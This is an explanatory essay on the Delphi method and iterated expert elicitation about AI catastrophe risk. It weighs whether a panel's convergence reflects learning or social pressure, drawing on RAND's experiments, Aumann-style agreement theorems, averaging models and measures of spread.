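# Whether Iterated Expert Elicitation on AI Risk Converges Through Information or Social Pressure

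## How iterated elicitation works and what convergence means

Expert elicitation is any structured way of obtaining estimates or probabilities from experts, often used when data are lacking. In iterated elicitation, the experts answer a question, see a summary of the others' answers, and then answer it again. The best-known version is the Delphi method, in which the experts stay anonymous to one another and go through two or more rounds. Companies, governments and medical bodies have used it for decades. Researchers now use it to estimate how soon AI systems will reach particular abilities and how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe.

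Experts' answers usually draw closer together from round to round. Suppose twenty experts estimate the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe before 2050. The middle half of their answers runs from 1% to 30% in round one and from 4% to 12% by round three. An official setting a safety budget must decide how much weight to give the narrower range, but two different processes could have produced the same numbers. If one panelist pointed out a mechanism that the rest had overlooked, and they changed their minds because of it, the agreement carries information. Alternatively, the panelists with the highest and lowest estimates may have moved toward the middle because they saw that they were outliers. In that case, the later range is worse than the earlier one because it hides uncertainty that remains.

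### From bomb estimates to long-range forecasts

Delphi began at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked for the US Air Force. RAND had already studied ways of pooling individual opinions, and in 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added repeated questioning with feedback (Dalkey, 1969, *The Delphi Method*). In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

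In the first exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American industry. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at the start and from 167 to 360 at the end, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. These figures imply a final ratio of highest to lowest answer of about 2 to 1, while Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, puts it at about 3 to 1. Either way, the ratio fell from 100 to 1 over five questionnaires. Each expert also had to choose which industries to bomb, and Brown reports that these choices had little in common beyond the steel industry, even though the panel came close to agreeing on the number of bombs.

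Delphi's reputation rests more on a second project. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) put questions about the next fifty years to six panels covering science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Eighty-two people took part, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. The method then spread quickly, though RAND also published *Delphi Assessment*, in which Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

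### One question through four questionnaires

The science panel's forecast about genetic engineering shows how the procedure works. In the first questionnaire, the organisers asked panelists to name inventions they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, but did not ask for any numbers. They drew up 49 items from the replies, including chemical control over heredity.

In the second questionnaire, each panelist spread probability over a series of time periods. The organisers then calculated the year by which each panelist thought the item had a 50% chance of having happened. They took the median (the middle answer) of these years and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.

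In the third questionnaire, the panelists learned that they agreed the event would happen but disagreed about when. They were asked for a new date, and for a brief explanation if it fell outside a stated period. The fourth questionnaire included the majority's date, 2000, and the minority's argument that the work might take longer or never succeed because it would require intervening in the embryo at a stage when nobody could reach it. The panelists then answered a final time, and the median of those answers became the panel's forecast.

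| Questionnaire | What the item asked about | Median | Middle half of answers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Chemical control over heredity | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 51 years |
| Third | Chemical control over hereditary defects | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 26 years |
| Fourth | Feasibility, not acceptance, of control over some hereditary defects | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 20 years |

This item was fairly typical. Across all the repeated questions in four of the panels, the final range was a median of about five-eighths as wide as the first. But the second column also matters, because this item's question changed twice between the first and final rounds.

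### What the three features are for

Dalkey lists three features that make a procedure a Delphi, each a remedy for a fault of committees. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals. In a meeting, the person who talks most sways the result, though how much people talk has little correlation with how much they know. Controlled feedback means that the organisers decide what panelists see between rounds. This reduces what Dalkey calls noise, the large part of committee talk that serves individual or group interests and does not help solve the problem.

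Statistical aggregation is the remedy for pressure to conform. The group's answer is the median or mean of the last-round answers, so members don't have to agree, and every opinion counts towards the result. Aggregation also has a mathematical advantage that doesn't depend on feedback. If the true value lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and the same holds in the other direction. The median is therefore always at least as close to the truth as half of the group. The error of the mean can never exceed the average of the individual errors. A panel gets both benefits in round one, before anyone has seen anyone else's answer, so later rounds are worth running only if they add something more.

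Gordon and Helmer thought Delphi spared its panelists the influence of oratory and prominent authority, but they conceded that feedback on the range of opinion still exerted a "milder form of anonymous social pressure". The procedure can also put pressure on dissenters. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967; the same Olaf Helmer) describes a version in which only respondents whose answers fall outside the middle half must defend or reconsider them. This serves its purpose of drawing out arguments the majority may have missed, but it also lets busy experts save time by moving their answer into the middle half.

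### Convergence, consensus and accuracy

Convergence is a fall in the spread of a panel's answers from one round to the next. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that the spread shrank with each succeeding round in most of RAND's exercises. Consensus is agreement that meets a threshold the study has set. A panel can have consensus without convergence if its members agreed from the start, and it can converge a long way and still miss the threshold.

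The organisers largely decide where the threshold lies. After a single round of dates, Gordon and Helmer themselves judged that there was a "reasonable consensus" on 10 of the 49 science items. Four decades later, Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, still found no general agreement on when a Delphi has reached consensus and should stop. They also separate both ideas from stability, where panelists repeat their earlier answers but may still be deeply divided.

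Accuracy is how close the answers, or their aggregate, are to the truth, and neither convergence nor consensus guarantees it. In 1963–64, the automation panel was asked when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. From one round to the next, the median moved from 1995 to 1990, and the middle half of answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. No such machine existed in 2000. Language models that can take tests of this kind in ordinary English appeared only in the 2020s, which fell within the earlier range but outside the later one. The population panel also missed. It expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but Bauman pointed out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* in 2020 that the world already had 7.8 billion.

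### How to measure spread

Whether a panel has converged depends partly on the measure. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. It doesn't depend on how far out the remaining answers lie, so it can fall steadily even if a handful of experts hold to an extreme view through every round. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean, uses every answer, so a few extreme ones can change it a lot. The full range depends only on the lowest and highest answers. On one statement in the study by Holey and colleagues, the standard deviation fell slightly between the last two rounds, from 1.65 to 1.56, while the full range did not change.

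The scale matters as much as the statistic. Dalkey found that RAND's subjects often gave answers to the same question that differed by a factor of 10,000, and that the answers were spread fairly evenly only after a logarithmic transformation. People seemed to be thinking in ratios. Probabilities need similar treatment, especially small ones, and the usual choice is log-odds:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

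On the log-odds scale, a move from 0.1% to 1% is large (2.3 units) and a move from 50% to 51% is tiny (0.04 units), though the two moves are about the same size in percentage points. If two experts put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and 30% and later lower their estimates to 1% and 5%, the gap between them falls from 20 percentage points to 4, which looks like strong convergence. In log-odds, the gap grows from 1.35 to 1.65. Estimates of AI catastrophe are often in the low percentages, so reporting spread only in percentage points can make a general drop in estimates look like convergence. Log-odds also have a drawback, because answers of exactly 0% or 100% become infinite and analysts must decide how to handle them.

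### Informational and normative influence

Feedback can move an expert in two ways. Under informational influence, people change an answer because they take others' answers or reasons as evidence about the truth. An expert may go from 2% to 6% after reading a rationale (the written reason behind an estimate) that describes a route to disaster they had overlooked. Even without a rationale, an expert who sees only that the median is 10% and believes the other panelists know as much about the subject has some reason to move towards it. Under normative influence, or social pressure, people change an answer to fit in or to avoid standing out. The same expert might report 6% while still believing 2%.

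Anonymity weakens normative influence without removing it. The other panelists cannot see who gave which answer, but the organisers generally can, and some people dislike being an outlier even when no one else knows. Gordon and Helmer recognised in 1964 that they could not tell the two influences apart, and they thought Delphi still needed research comparing "social pressure and persuasive reasoning" as causes of convergence.

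### Convergence without influence

Several other things can narrow a panel's answers with no panelist influencing another.

Estimates may converge simply because panelists come to understand the question better. Experts who read "AI catastrophe" as human extinction will give very different probabilities from those who read it as a million deaths, and a definition will close part of the gap. The automation panel's IQ test question began as one about machines becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth, and in the last round it gained a note explaining what "comprehends" meant. Gordon and Helmer could only guess how much of the narrowing on such items came from clearer wording. Rewording can also do more than clarify. Holey and colleagues rephrased some of their statements between rounds expressly to move towards consensus, and people who accept a milder statement have not necessarily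 changed their view of the original.

Asking a panel the same question twice can make its answers converge even without feedback. Each answer combines a settled view with momentary error. People who gave extreme answers probably had large errors in that direction, so their next answers will tend to be nearer the middle. This drift alone does not narrow the panel's spread, because new errors move other people's answers outward. If settled views have variance V and errors have variance E, the panel's variance is V + E both times. The variance shrinks if people take more care the second time, or if they blend their new answer with the one they remember. For example, the average of two answers with independent errors has variance V + E/2. In a small 1964 RAND experiment that Brown describes, a control group answered twice without feedback, and its answers converged, though less sharply than those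 of the group that received feedback.

Attrition, the loss of panelists between rounds, can produce agreement even when nobody changes their mind. Holey and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi with twelve students. Agreement with one statement was 58% in round one, 70% in round two, and 59% in round three. Two students skipped round two, and both disagreed with the statement when they returned in round three. If they had taken part in round two and disagreed, agreement would have been seven out of twelve, or 58%, the same as in round one.

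The form's default answers also affect convergence. Starting each slider at the group's median will pull careless answers towards it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead filled in its 272 experts' own earlier answers to save them effort. This kind of default makes it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, which works against convergence and can make a panel look more settled than it is.

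Events between rounds can also change people's answers. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, Gordon and Helmer asked their war panel for the probability of another major war within ten years. None of the people who answered both times raised their figure, and the median cut was a fifth of the original value. The organisers attributed this to events in the intervening months. AI panels are very exposed to this effect, since a major model release can easily fall between two questionnaires.

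### Why AI risk is a hard case

For many subjects, researchers can check whether convergence made estimates more accurate. Dalkey's 1968 experiments used almanac questions with known answers, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, and with feedback the group estimate improved more often than it got worse. Researchers can't check estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 this way, because the date is decades off and nobody would be alive to score the forecast if the catastrophe were human extinction.

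Even waiting for the outcome would give only limited evidence of whether a forecast was good. The war panel's median was a 10% chance of a major war within ten years, and the ten years passed without a third world war. A forecaster who said 2% gave that outcome a probability of 98%, and one who said 10% gave it 90%, so the outcome favours the lower figure by a ratio of only about 1.09 to 1. Telling such forecasters apart requires many comparable questions, and there are few about AI catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that there are no historical base rates for calibrating estimates of risks like misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

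Researchers can calculate how much the panelists agree as soon as the last questionnaire comes back, before anyone can measure how accurate the answers are. Agreement is a reasonable substitute for accuracy only to the extent that the panelists changed their answers because they learned something true.

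## What the information and social pressure explanations predict

The best theoretical case for reading convergence as learning is a theorem from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). Aumann considered two people who start from the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. Each then learns different things and forms a posterior, a probability that takes the new evidence into account. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people must know the two posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

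To prove this, let C be the set of situations that their common knowledge leaves open. The first person's posterior is p whatever that person has observed within C. The probability of the event given C is an average of those posteriors, so it is also p. By the same reasoning, the second person's posteriors average to q. Both averages use the same prior and cover the same set, so p equals q.

The proof is based on the idea that an opinion is itself evidence. Cowen and Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows" (quoted in Econlib 2015). Even a median presented without any rationale can therefore be a good reason to revise an estimate.

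### How rational people would reach agreement

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how two people could come to have common knowledge of each other's views, which Aumann had not done. The process looks much like a Delphi with two panelists. The two people state their probabilities in turn, and each revises after hearing the other. If they share a prior and can distinguish only a finite number of situations, they always end up agreeing. In nearly all cases, one exchange takes them to the probability they would have reached by sharing all their evidence.

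The exceptions matter for panels that exchange only numbers, because their members can agree without sharing the information that would settle the question. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives an example with dice. Two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the results match. Whatever they rolled, both say one in six, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's estimates. If both had rolled a six and said so, both would have raised their estimates to 100%.

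The same review gives an example in which two people start in agreement and both rightly change their estimates. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Each person sees one flip, chosen at random, without knowing which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both put the probability that the coin favours heads at 90%. When the first person announces this figure, the second realises that the first also saw heads, quite possibly on the other flip, and moves to about 94%. The first then does the same. Each used the other's figure to work out what the other had seen, and neither was compromising, since they already agreed.

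Aaronson (2004), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, shows how much this differs from ordinary conversation. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice, having heard this, says 90%. Most people in her position would expect Bob to move to 10% or 15% out of politeness. A rational Alice who shares Bob's prior should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, because she already took what she learned from his first estimate into account in her own. Aaronson also proved that reaching agreement need not take impossibly long. The number of messages two people need to agree within a margin ε, with high probability, grows roughly as 1/ε², however much they know. Halving the margin takes about four times as many messages. A similar result holds for three or more people.

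### How much the theorems assume

Real panels fall short of these conditions in several ways. Aaronson lists some of the usual ones: people discard evidence they dislike, read the same statement differently, or do not report their opinions candidly. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found that Aumann's proof needs more than a shared prior. It must also be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that each revises by the rules of probability, that each knows what they know, and that each revises only on true propositions. Lederman constructed cases in which relaxing any one of these assumptions lets two people go on disagreeing openly, even though both in fact reason correctly from a common prior.

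The shared prior is probably the hardest assumption to defend for AI risk. Experts on bridge failures can start from the record of past failures, but experts on AI catastrophe have no such record. One may start from the history of new technologies, and another from what happens when a more capable species meets a less capable one. They could exchange every fact they have and still differ, so continued disagreement on such a panel is weak evidence that anyone is being stubborn.

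Agreement is also hard to interpret. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people. The only exceptions are sequences in which one person states complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. With the right private evidence, two people could rationally both say 25% for several turns and then jump together to 75%. An analyst who has only the numbers from each round therefore cannot prove that a panel was behaving irrationally. To say anything about causes, the analyst needs some information about what the panelists knew, what feedback they saw, or how they would have answered under other conditions.

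### Pressure in an anonymous panel

Bolger and Wright (2011) reviewed social psychology research in *Improving the Delphi process* and concluded that both normative and informational pressures towards consensus remain even in anonymous panels. Their account is the best support for the social pressure explanation, because it does not depend on a domineering chairman or on panelists knowing one another's names.

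In one of their examples, panelists who see how sure the others are may treat confidence as a sign of status, even where it is a poor guide to expertise. The majority's influence is a larger concern. Bolger and Wright found that consensus strongly affects the final outcome and can make it less accurate when a minority has a valid point. On an AI panel, the minority might be two people who have worked on a failure that the other eighteen have only heard of, and the feedback would show their estimates as the tail of a histogram.

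Bolger and Wright also draw on experiments in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then revises the estimate. People in these experiments usually change their answers too little. This is compatible with the review's point about conformity, because people can give too little weight to other opinions in general and still give way in the particular cases where they were right. Bolger and Wright argue that for the panel to gain from feedback, those further from the truth must change more than those closer to it, and the change must be mostly in the right direction. How far the panel converges is not part of this condition.

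### Convergence by averaging

A simple model makes it clear how little convergence needs. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a rule that they trace largely to the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they heard in the last one:

new opinion of i = Tᵢ₁ × opinion of 1 + Tᵢ₂ × opinion of 2 + … + Tᵢₙ × opinion of n

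The weight Tᵢⱼ is how much person i takes person j's opinion into account, and j can be i. Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. The group ends in complete agreement if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, and opinions do not merely cycle. The person with the lowest opinion must sooner or later take in a higher one, and the person with the highest must take in a lower one, so the gap between them closes.

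People following this rule don't check whether an opinion is well founded or whether they have already heard it through someone else. The final opinion is a weighted average of the opening ones, and its quality depends on the weights. If everyone listens only to one person, they all adopt that person's first answer, including any errors. If everyone weighs all opinions equally, they reach the plain average in one round. That average will be close to the truth if the group is large and its members' errors are independent and unbiased. Golub and Jackson proved that a growing group converges to the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero, regardless of how quickly the group reaches consensus.

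They also note that the same rule describes people who care only about matching those around them. The formula is the same whether T measures respect for other people's knowledge or discomfort at differing from them, so a good fit between DeGroot averaging and a panel's answers is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Suppose, for example, that five experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The organisers report the median, 5%, and each expert moves halfway towards it. The table compares this with two other cases. In one, the experts move halfway towards the mean. In the other, they move halfway towards 20% because the expert who gave that figure has written a convincing rationale.

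| | Round one | Halfway to the median | Halfway to the mean | Halfway to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (%) | 1, 2, 5, 20, 50 | 3, 3.5, 5, 12.5, 27.5 | 8.3, 8.8, 10.3, 17.8, 32.8 | 10.5, 11, 12.5, 20, 35 |
| Median (%) | 5 | 5 | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| Mean (%) | 15.6 | 10.3 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 18.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

The standard deviation halves in all three cases, so the amount of convergence cannot distinguish them. When the experts move towards the median, the median stays at 5% but the mean falls by a third, even though no one has learned anything about AI. Two more such rounds would lower the mean to about 6.3%.

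The median stays the same when people move towards it because those below it remain at or below it and those above it remain at or above it, even if each person moves by a different fraction. (This is exact for an odd number of panelists. With an even number, the median can shift slightly within the gap between the two middle answers.) The mean, however, can change. If everyone moves a fraction w of the way, the new mean is (1 − w) × old mean + w × median. Wherever a few high estimates pull the mean above the median, as in this example, attraction to the median is enough to lower the reported average risk. The same happens when moves are measured in log-odds. If the five experts move halfway on that scale, the median again stays at 5% and the mean falls further, to 7.9%.

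### What narrowing does to error

Convergence can make panelists more accurate as individuals while making their combined answer worse. For any panel answering one question, the following holds exactly:

average squared error of the panelists = (mean − truth)² + variance of the answers

The first term on the right is the squared error of the panel's mean, and the variance is the squared standard deviation. Suppose all the existing evidence best supports a probability of 20%. In round one, the five experts' average squared error is 362, of which 19 comes from the error of the mean and 343 from the spread. After they move halfway to the median, the average squared error falls to 180, of which 94 comes from the error of the mean and 86 from the spread. The panelists are now more accurate on average, but an official who relies on the mean has a figure 9.7 points too low instead of 4.4.

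Over many questions, errors can be separated in another way. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, treat an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. If n people share a bias b, and their random errors are independent with variance σ², then:

expected squared error of the mean = b² + σ²/n

Averaging judgments reduces their random error but not their bias. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that if most individual judgments are too high, their mean will tend to be too high, and the apparent agreement may make people more confident in it.

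Experts' random errors are seldom independent, either. AI researchers read the same papers, use the same models and have often learned from the same teachers, so a mistake that one of them makes on a question is likely to turn up in others' answers too. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the mean becomes σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent experts gives the effective number of experts:

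effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For twenty experts with r = 0.3, the effective number is 20/6.7, or about three. Doubling the panel to forty barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or 3.3 here. If each expert's random error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the random error of the mean has a standard deviation of 2.2 points when the twenty experts are independent and 5.8 points when r = 0.3.

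An analyst cannot detect this from the answers to a single question, since an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together and adds nothing to the spread. Feedback makes the problem worse because panelists who move towards the same median each take on part of its error, so their errors become more correlated as their answers become more alike. If all twenty adopt the round-one median, the final aggregate is exactly as accurate as that median, but the spread is zero, and an analyst who used the spread to measure uncertainty would wrongly conclude that there was none.

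### When yielding is the rational choice

Moving towards the median is often what a careful expert should do. If twenty experts are equally well informed and their errors are equally correlated, none of them has a reason to favour their own answer. Each should give it a weight of one-twentieth and move almost all the way to the average of the others' answers. An expert who moves only halfway here gives their own answer too much weight.

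Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's experiments suggest that people are too attached to their first answers. In one condition, 34 students, paid for accuracy, estimated the calories in twenty foods, saw five estimates drawn at random from other people's, and could then revise. Their average error fell from 91.2 to 76.2 calories, so seeing strangers' estimates helped even without explanations. But they kept their original answer 52.5% of the time, and averaging their own estimate with the other five would have reduced the error to 55.2. Other students, who saw six estimates without being told which food they were for, did better than those who knew, with an error of 66.0. They had no opinion of their own, so they weighed the others' more evenly.

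Calorie estimates are an easy case for averaging because the organisers collected them separately, so the errors had a good chance of cancelling. A panelist estimating AI risk has more reason to stay away from the average. If the other nineteen panelists all took their figure from the same well-known report, their agreement adds little to the evidence in that report. An expert with evidence the others lack should also give their own estimate more than a twentieth of the weight. Still, an expert who moves from 30% to 15% after seeing a median of 5% may have reasoned well, though embarrassment could have led to the same revision.

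### Observations that could separate the explanations

Since movement towards the median fits both explanations, the useful evidence lies in other features of the revisions.

One way to distinguish the two explanations is to check whether the median moves. Attraction to the median cannot shift it, so if it goes from 5% to 12%, something else must have moved at least some panelists across the old median or away from it. A good argument could do that, but so could a new AI model, a reworded question or feedback that emphasised the mean. Where the answer is known, researchers can also check whether the median moved towards the truth. Dalkey described the pull of the truth on panelists as distinct from the pull of the group's answer. If the average panelist becomes more accurate, that is much weaker evidence of learning, because people who conform to an accurate median also get closer to the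 truth.

The two explanations also differ on which panelists should move most. If panelists are learning, the badly informed should move more than the well informed. If they are yielding to pressure, movement should depend on how far they are from the group, regardless of what they know. These predictions overlap when the median is a good one, because the outliers are then mostly the people who know least. A useful test therefore compares panelists who are equally far from the median but differ in how well they have done on related questions. Confidence is a poor substitute for that record. Bolger and colleagues had 252 people answer ten short-term forecasting questions, then showed each of them twice as many answers against their own as in favour. People's initial confidence did not predict whether they changed their minds, though those who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking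 changed more often.

Outliers can also move inward for a reason unrelated to the group. In a thesis, Epstein (2025) examined surveys that asked 3,427 people the same questions twice and found that answers near the end of a scale tended to move away from it, more than random error or new evidence could explain. Estimates of 1% or 2% are near the end of a probability scale, so they may move in the same way. A panel's organisers need a control group that receives no feedback, like the one RAND used in 1964, before they can attribute such movement to information or social pressure.

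Organisers can also test whether reasons or numbers change panelists' estimates more by giving some panelists only the median and others only the rationales. Bolger and Wright expect rich reasoning to be the best cue to the truth. The dice example shows why, since people can agree on a figure without sharing the decisive facts. If a new argument moves people even when it comes from a single dissenter, and repeating an argument moves them no further, they are probably responding to its content. If they follow the larger camp whatever it argues, social pressure becomes a more likely explanation, though the size of a camp is also some evidence. Experimenters can test this further by showing panelists a false median, which carries no information about what the others really think.

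The information explanation also predicts that only unexpected feedback should change a panelist's estimate, because a rational person's estimate already accounts for everything they expect to hear. This follows from the result behind Aaronson's example of Alice and Bob. Organisers could test the prediction by asking each panelist in round one to guess the group's median. Suppose someone guesses 5%, estimates the risk at 30%, sees a median of 5% and then drops to 15%. They have learned almost nothing about their colleagues' views, so the drop needs another explanation. The test works only if the round-one instructions did not ask panelists to set other people's opinions aside.

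The timing of revisions helps distinguish the two explanations for a similar reason. Once panelists have taken account of the first median, the second contains mostly the same information, so moving towards it counts that information twice. Golub and Jackson identify this error in people who follow the DeGroot rule. If panelists see only numbers and their estimates keep narrowing through a third and fourth round, they are therefore more likely to be double counting or conforming than learning. Some of this narrowing could still come from panelists who learn slowly, and continued revision would be reasonable if each round included new rationales.

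Finally, panelists who changed their answers because they learned something should still give the new answers some weeks later, even when nobody, including the organisers, can trace their answers. Panelists who changed their answers to fit in have no reason to keep the new ones in private, and may return to the old ones. Organisers can check by asking again anonymously, without repeating the feedback. A lasting change is not conclusive, because people sometimes come to believe a position they first adopted for comfort. A partial return may only mean that they have forgotten the argument. But if most panelists went back to their round-one answers with no news in between, it would be hard to argue that the panel had converged by learning.

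## Experiments comparing panel accuracy before and after feedback

Most researchers who have tested Delphi checked whether a panel's answer was closer to the truth after feedback than before it, without trying to separate learning from social pressure. This comparison is a useful starting point because if feedback never improved accuracy, there would be little learning to explain. Dalkey's 1968 experiments at RAND are especially informative because he also tracked who changed their answers and in which direction.

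### The RAND experiments

The subjects were paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. In a standard session, a group answered twenty almanac questions, such as how many suicides the United States recorded in 1967. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. They then saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again. They received no other information between rounds, so any improvement had to come from what they already knew or from one another's answers.

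Eleven of these groups answered a total of 220 questions. After feedback, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and did not change on 80. Of the medians that changed, 64% improved. If changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, a result this lopsided would have occurred less than 1% of the time. In every group, the median improved on at least as many questions as it worsened on. However, the median did not improve on 131 of the 220 questions, and the overall gain in accuracy was small compared with how far the answers had converged.

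People may also improve by thinking again, so Dalkey had two groups answer a second time without feedback. The table compares their results with the main result and with those of an experiment in which students received feedback and then talked.

| Change in the group's answer | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven groups, after feedback | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| One group, a day later, without feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
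| One group, half an hour later, without feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 23 students, after feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The same 23 students, after then talking in small groups | 9 | 3 | 8 |

Reconsidering their answers without feedback did not help either group. The results of the third round, when both groups received feedback, are less clear than Dalkey's statement that the groups definitely improved. The half-hour group improved on nine questions and got worse on five, while the other group improved on six and got worse on six. With only twenty questions in each comparison, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The main evidence that feedback helped comes from the combined results of the eleven groups.

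The most striking improvement came when Dalkey asked 30 students for a low, a middle and a high estimate instead of a single figure. The median of their middle estimates improved on ten questions, stayed the same on nine and got worse on one. Perhaps having to state their uncertainty helps people notice when their own answer is unreliable. That experiment had no control group, but an earlier one did. In the earlier experiment, the students who gave three estimates improved on 14 questions and got worse on five, while the control group improved on seven and got worse on one.

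### Feedback compared with discussion

Dalkey also compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. Ten graduate students working as summer consultants at RAND formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and another ten by questionnaire, with members in separate cubicles for the questionnaires. In the discussions, a randomly chosen leader had the group list what it knew, work out several routes to an answer, and then try to agree. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7.

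This is weak evidence, since a fair coin tossed 20 times gives 13 or more heads about 13% of the time. Dalkey acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant on its own, though a separate test based on ranks favoured the questionnaires. In the experiment with 23 students, discussion in groups of three (and one pair) made almost as many answers worse as better.

The clearest result in Delphi's favour came from a study by Campbell, which Dalkey describes. Graduate students, some with business experience, made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups' final forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices, and forecasts from groups free to choose their own method were more accurate on 2. Forecasting real events is closer to what expert panels do than answering almanac questions. However, all the indices depended on the same economy, so a group that misjudged its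 direction would probably miss several at once. The 15 decided cases are therefore weaker evidence than 15 independent tests would be.

Campbell then had each group meet to discuss four or five of the indices. Discussion made the Delphi groups' answers worse in seven cases out of nine, but it improved the other groups' answers in six out of nine. One possible reason is that the Delphi groups had less room to improve. Dalkey also found in the almanac experiments that when a group was already very accurate, any change was likely to make its answer worse. Dalkey concluded from all three studies that discussion tends to make group estimates less accurate. The studies better support Dalkey's more modest claim that discussion has no advantage over averaging people's separate answers.

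### Which students changed their answers

The best predictor of whether students changed an answer was its distance from the median. The chance of a change rose almost linearly with that distance, up to about twice the gap between the median and the quartile. Many more students than Dalkey expected moved exactly to the nearest quartile. Some may have wanted to stop being outliers while changing their answers as little as possible. But students who partly trusted the group and still thought its median was too low could have made the same move.

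Dalkey divided the students on each question into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts tended to be more accurate from the start. This difference can make the group's average more accurate even if the swingers learn nothing except what that average is. Suppose the true answer is 100, ten holdouts average 90, and ten swingers average 150. The group's average is 120. If the swingers all move to 120, the group's average falls to 105, and its error shrinks from 20 to 5. The average improves because the less accurate students moved further toward it, and it would not have changed if everyone had moved the same fraction of the way.

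Dalkey thought this explained only part of the improvement. The whole group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions before feedback and on 125 afterwards. Dalkey argued that convergence alone could not produce this increase, because holdouts who start out more accurate than the group should remain so. That is not always true. In the example, the holdouts are off by 10 throughout, while the group's error falls from 20 to 5. The group can overtake them because the truth lies between their average and the group's initial average. The rise from 94 to 125 is therefore weaker evidence than Dalkey supposed for a process beyond convergence.

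Dalkey also sorted the first-round answers by their distance from the median and from the truth, then measured how much students changed them. Distance from the median had by far the larger effect. But among answers equally far from the median, students made larger changes to those further from the truth, which is harder to explain by convergence. Dalkey compared the two effects to physical forces, a strong pull toward the median and a weaker pull toward the truth.

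This comes close to a test of learning, since it compares people under similar group pressure whose answers differed in quality. The students had no new facts, so those who moved further may have sensed that their first answer was a poor guess, or recognised the median as more plausible once they saw it. Dalkey could not tell from the data why they moved further.

Häder (1996), in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik*, found much the same imbalance in Germany. Panels of 20 and 32 people estimated over three rounds how young Germans had answered a survey, and saw their panel's averages and spread between rounds. The error fell on 63% of the 58 tasks, but the answers moved more towards the truth than towards the panel's previous average in only 33 of 192 comparisons.

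Häder explains how both results can hold. If the panel's average lies between a person's answer and the truth, moving to the average always brings that person closer to the truth. If the truth lies between the person's answer and the average, moving towards the average helps until the person goes too far past the truth. Moving towards the average is bound to hurt only when the person's answer lies between the average and the truth. Attraction to the group can therefore make many people more accurate even when nothing else moves them.

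### Why there was too much convergence

In round one, agreement was some indication of accuracy. When Dalkey averaged over many questions, the group's error rose in proportion to the standard deviation of its answers. For individual questions the correlation was only 0.26, so a narrow spread did not guarantee a good answer. The errors were also larger than they would have been if the students' answers had simply scattered around the truth, which means students must have made some of the same mistakes.

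After feedback, the same spread of answers was associated with a larger error than before. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred", because the spread had fallen much more than accuracy had improved.

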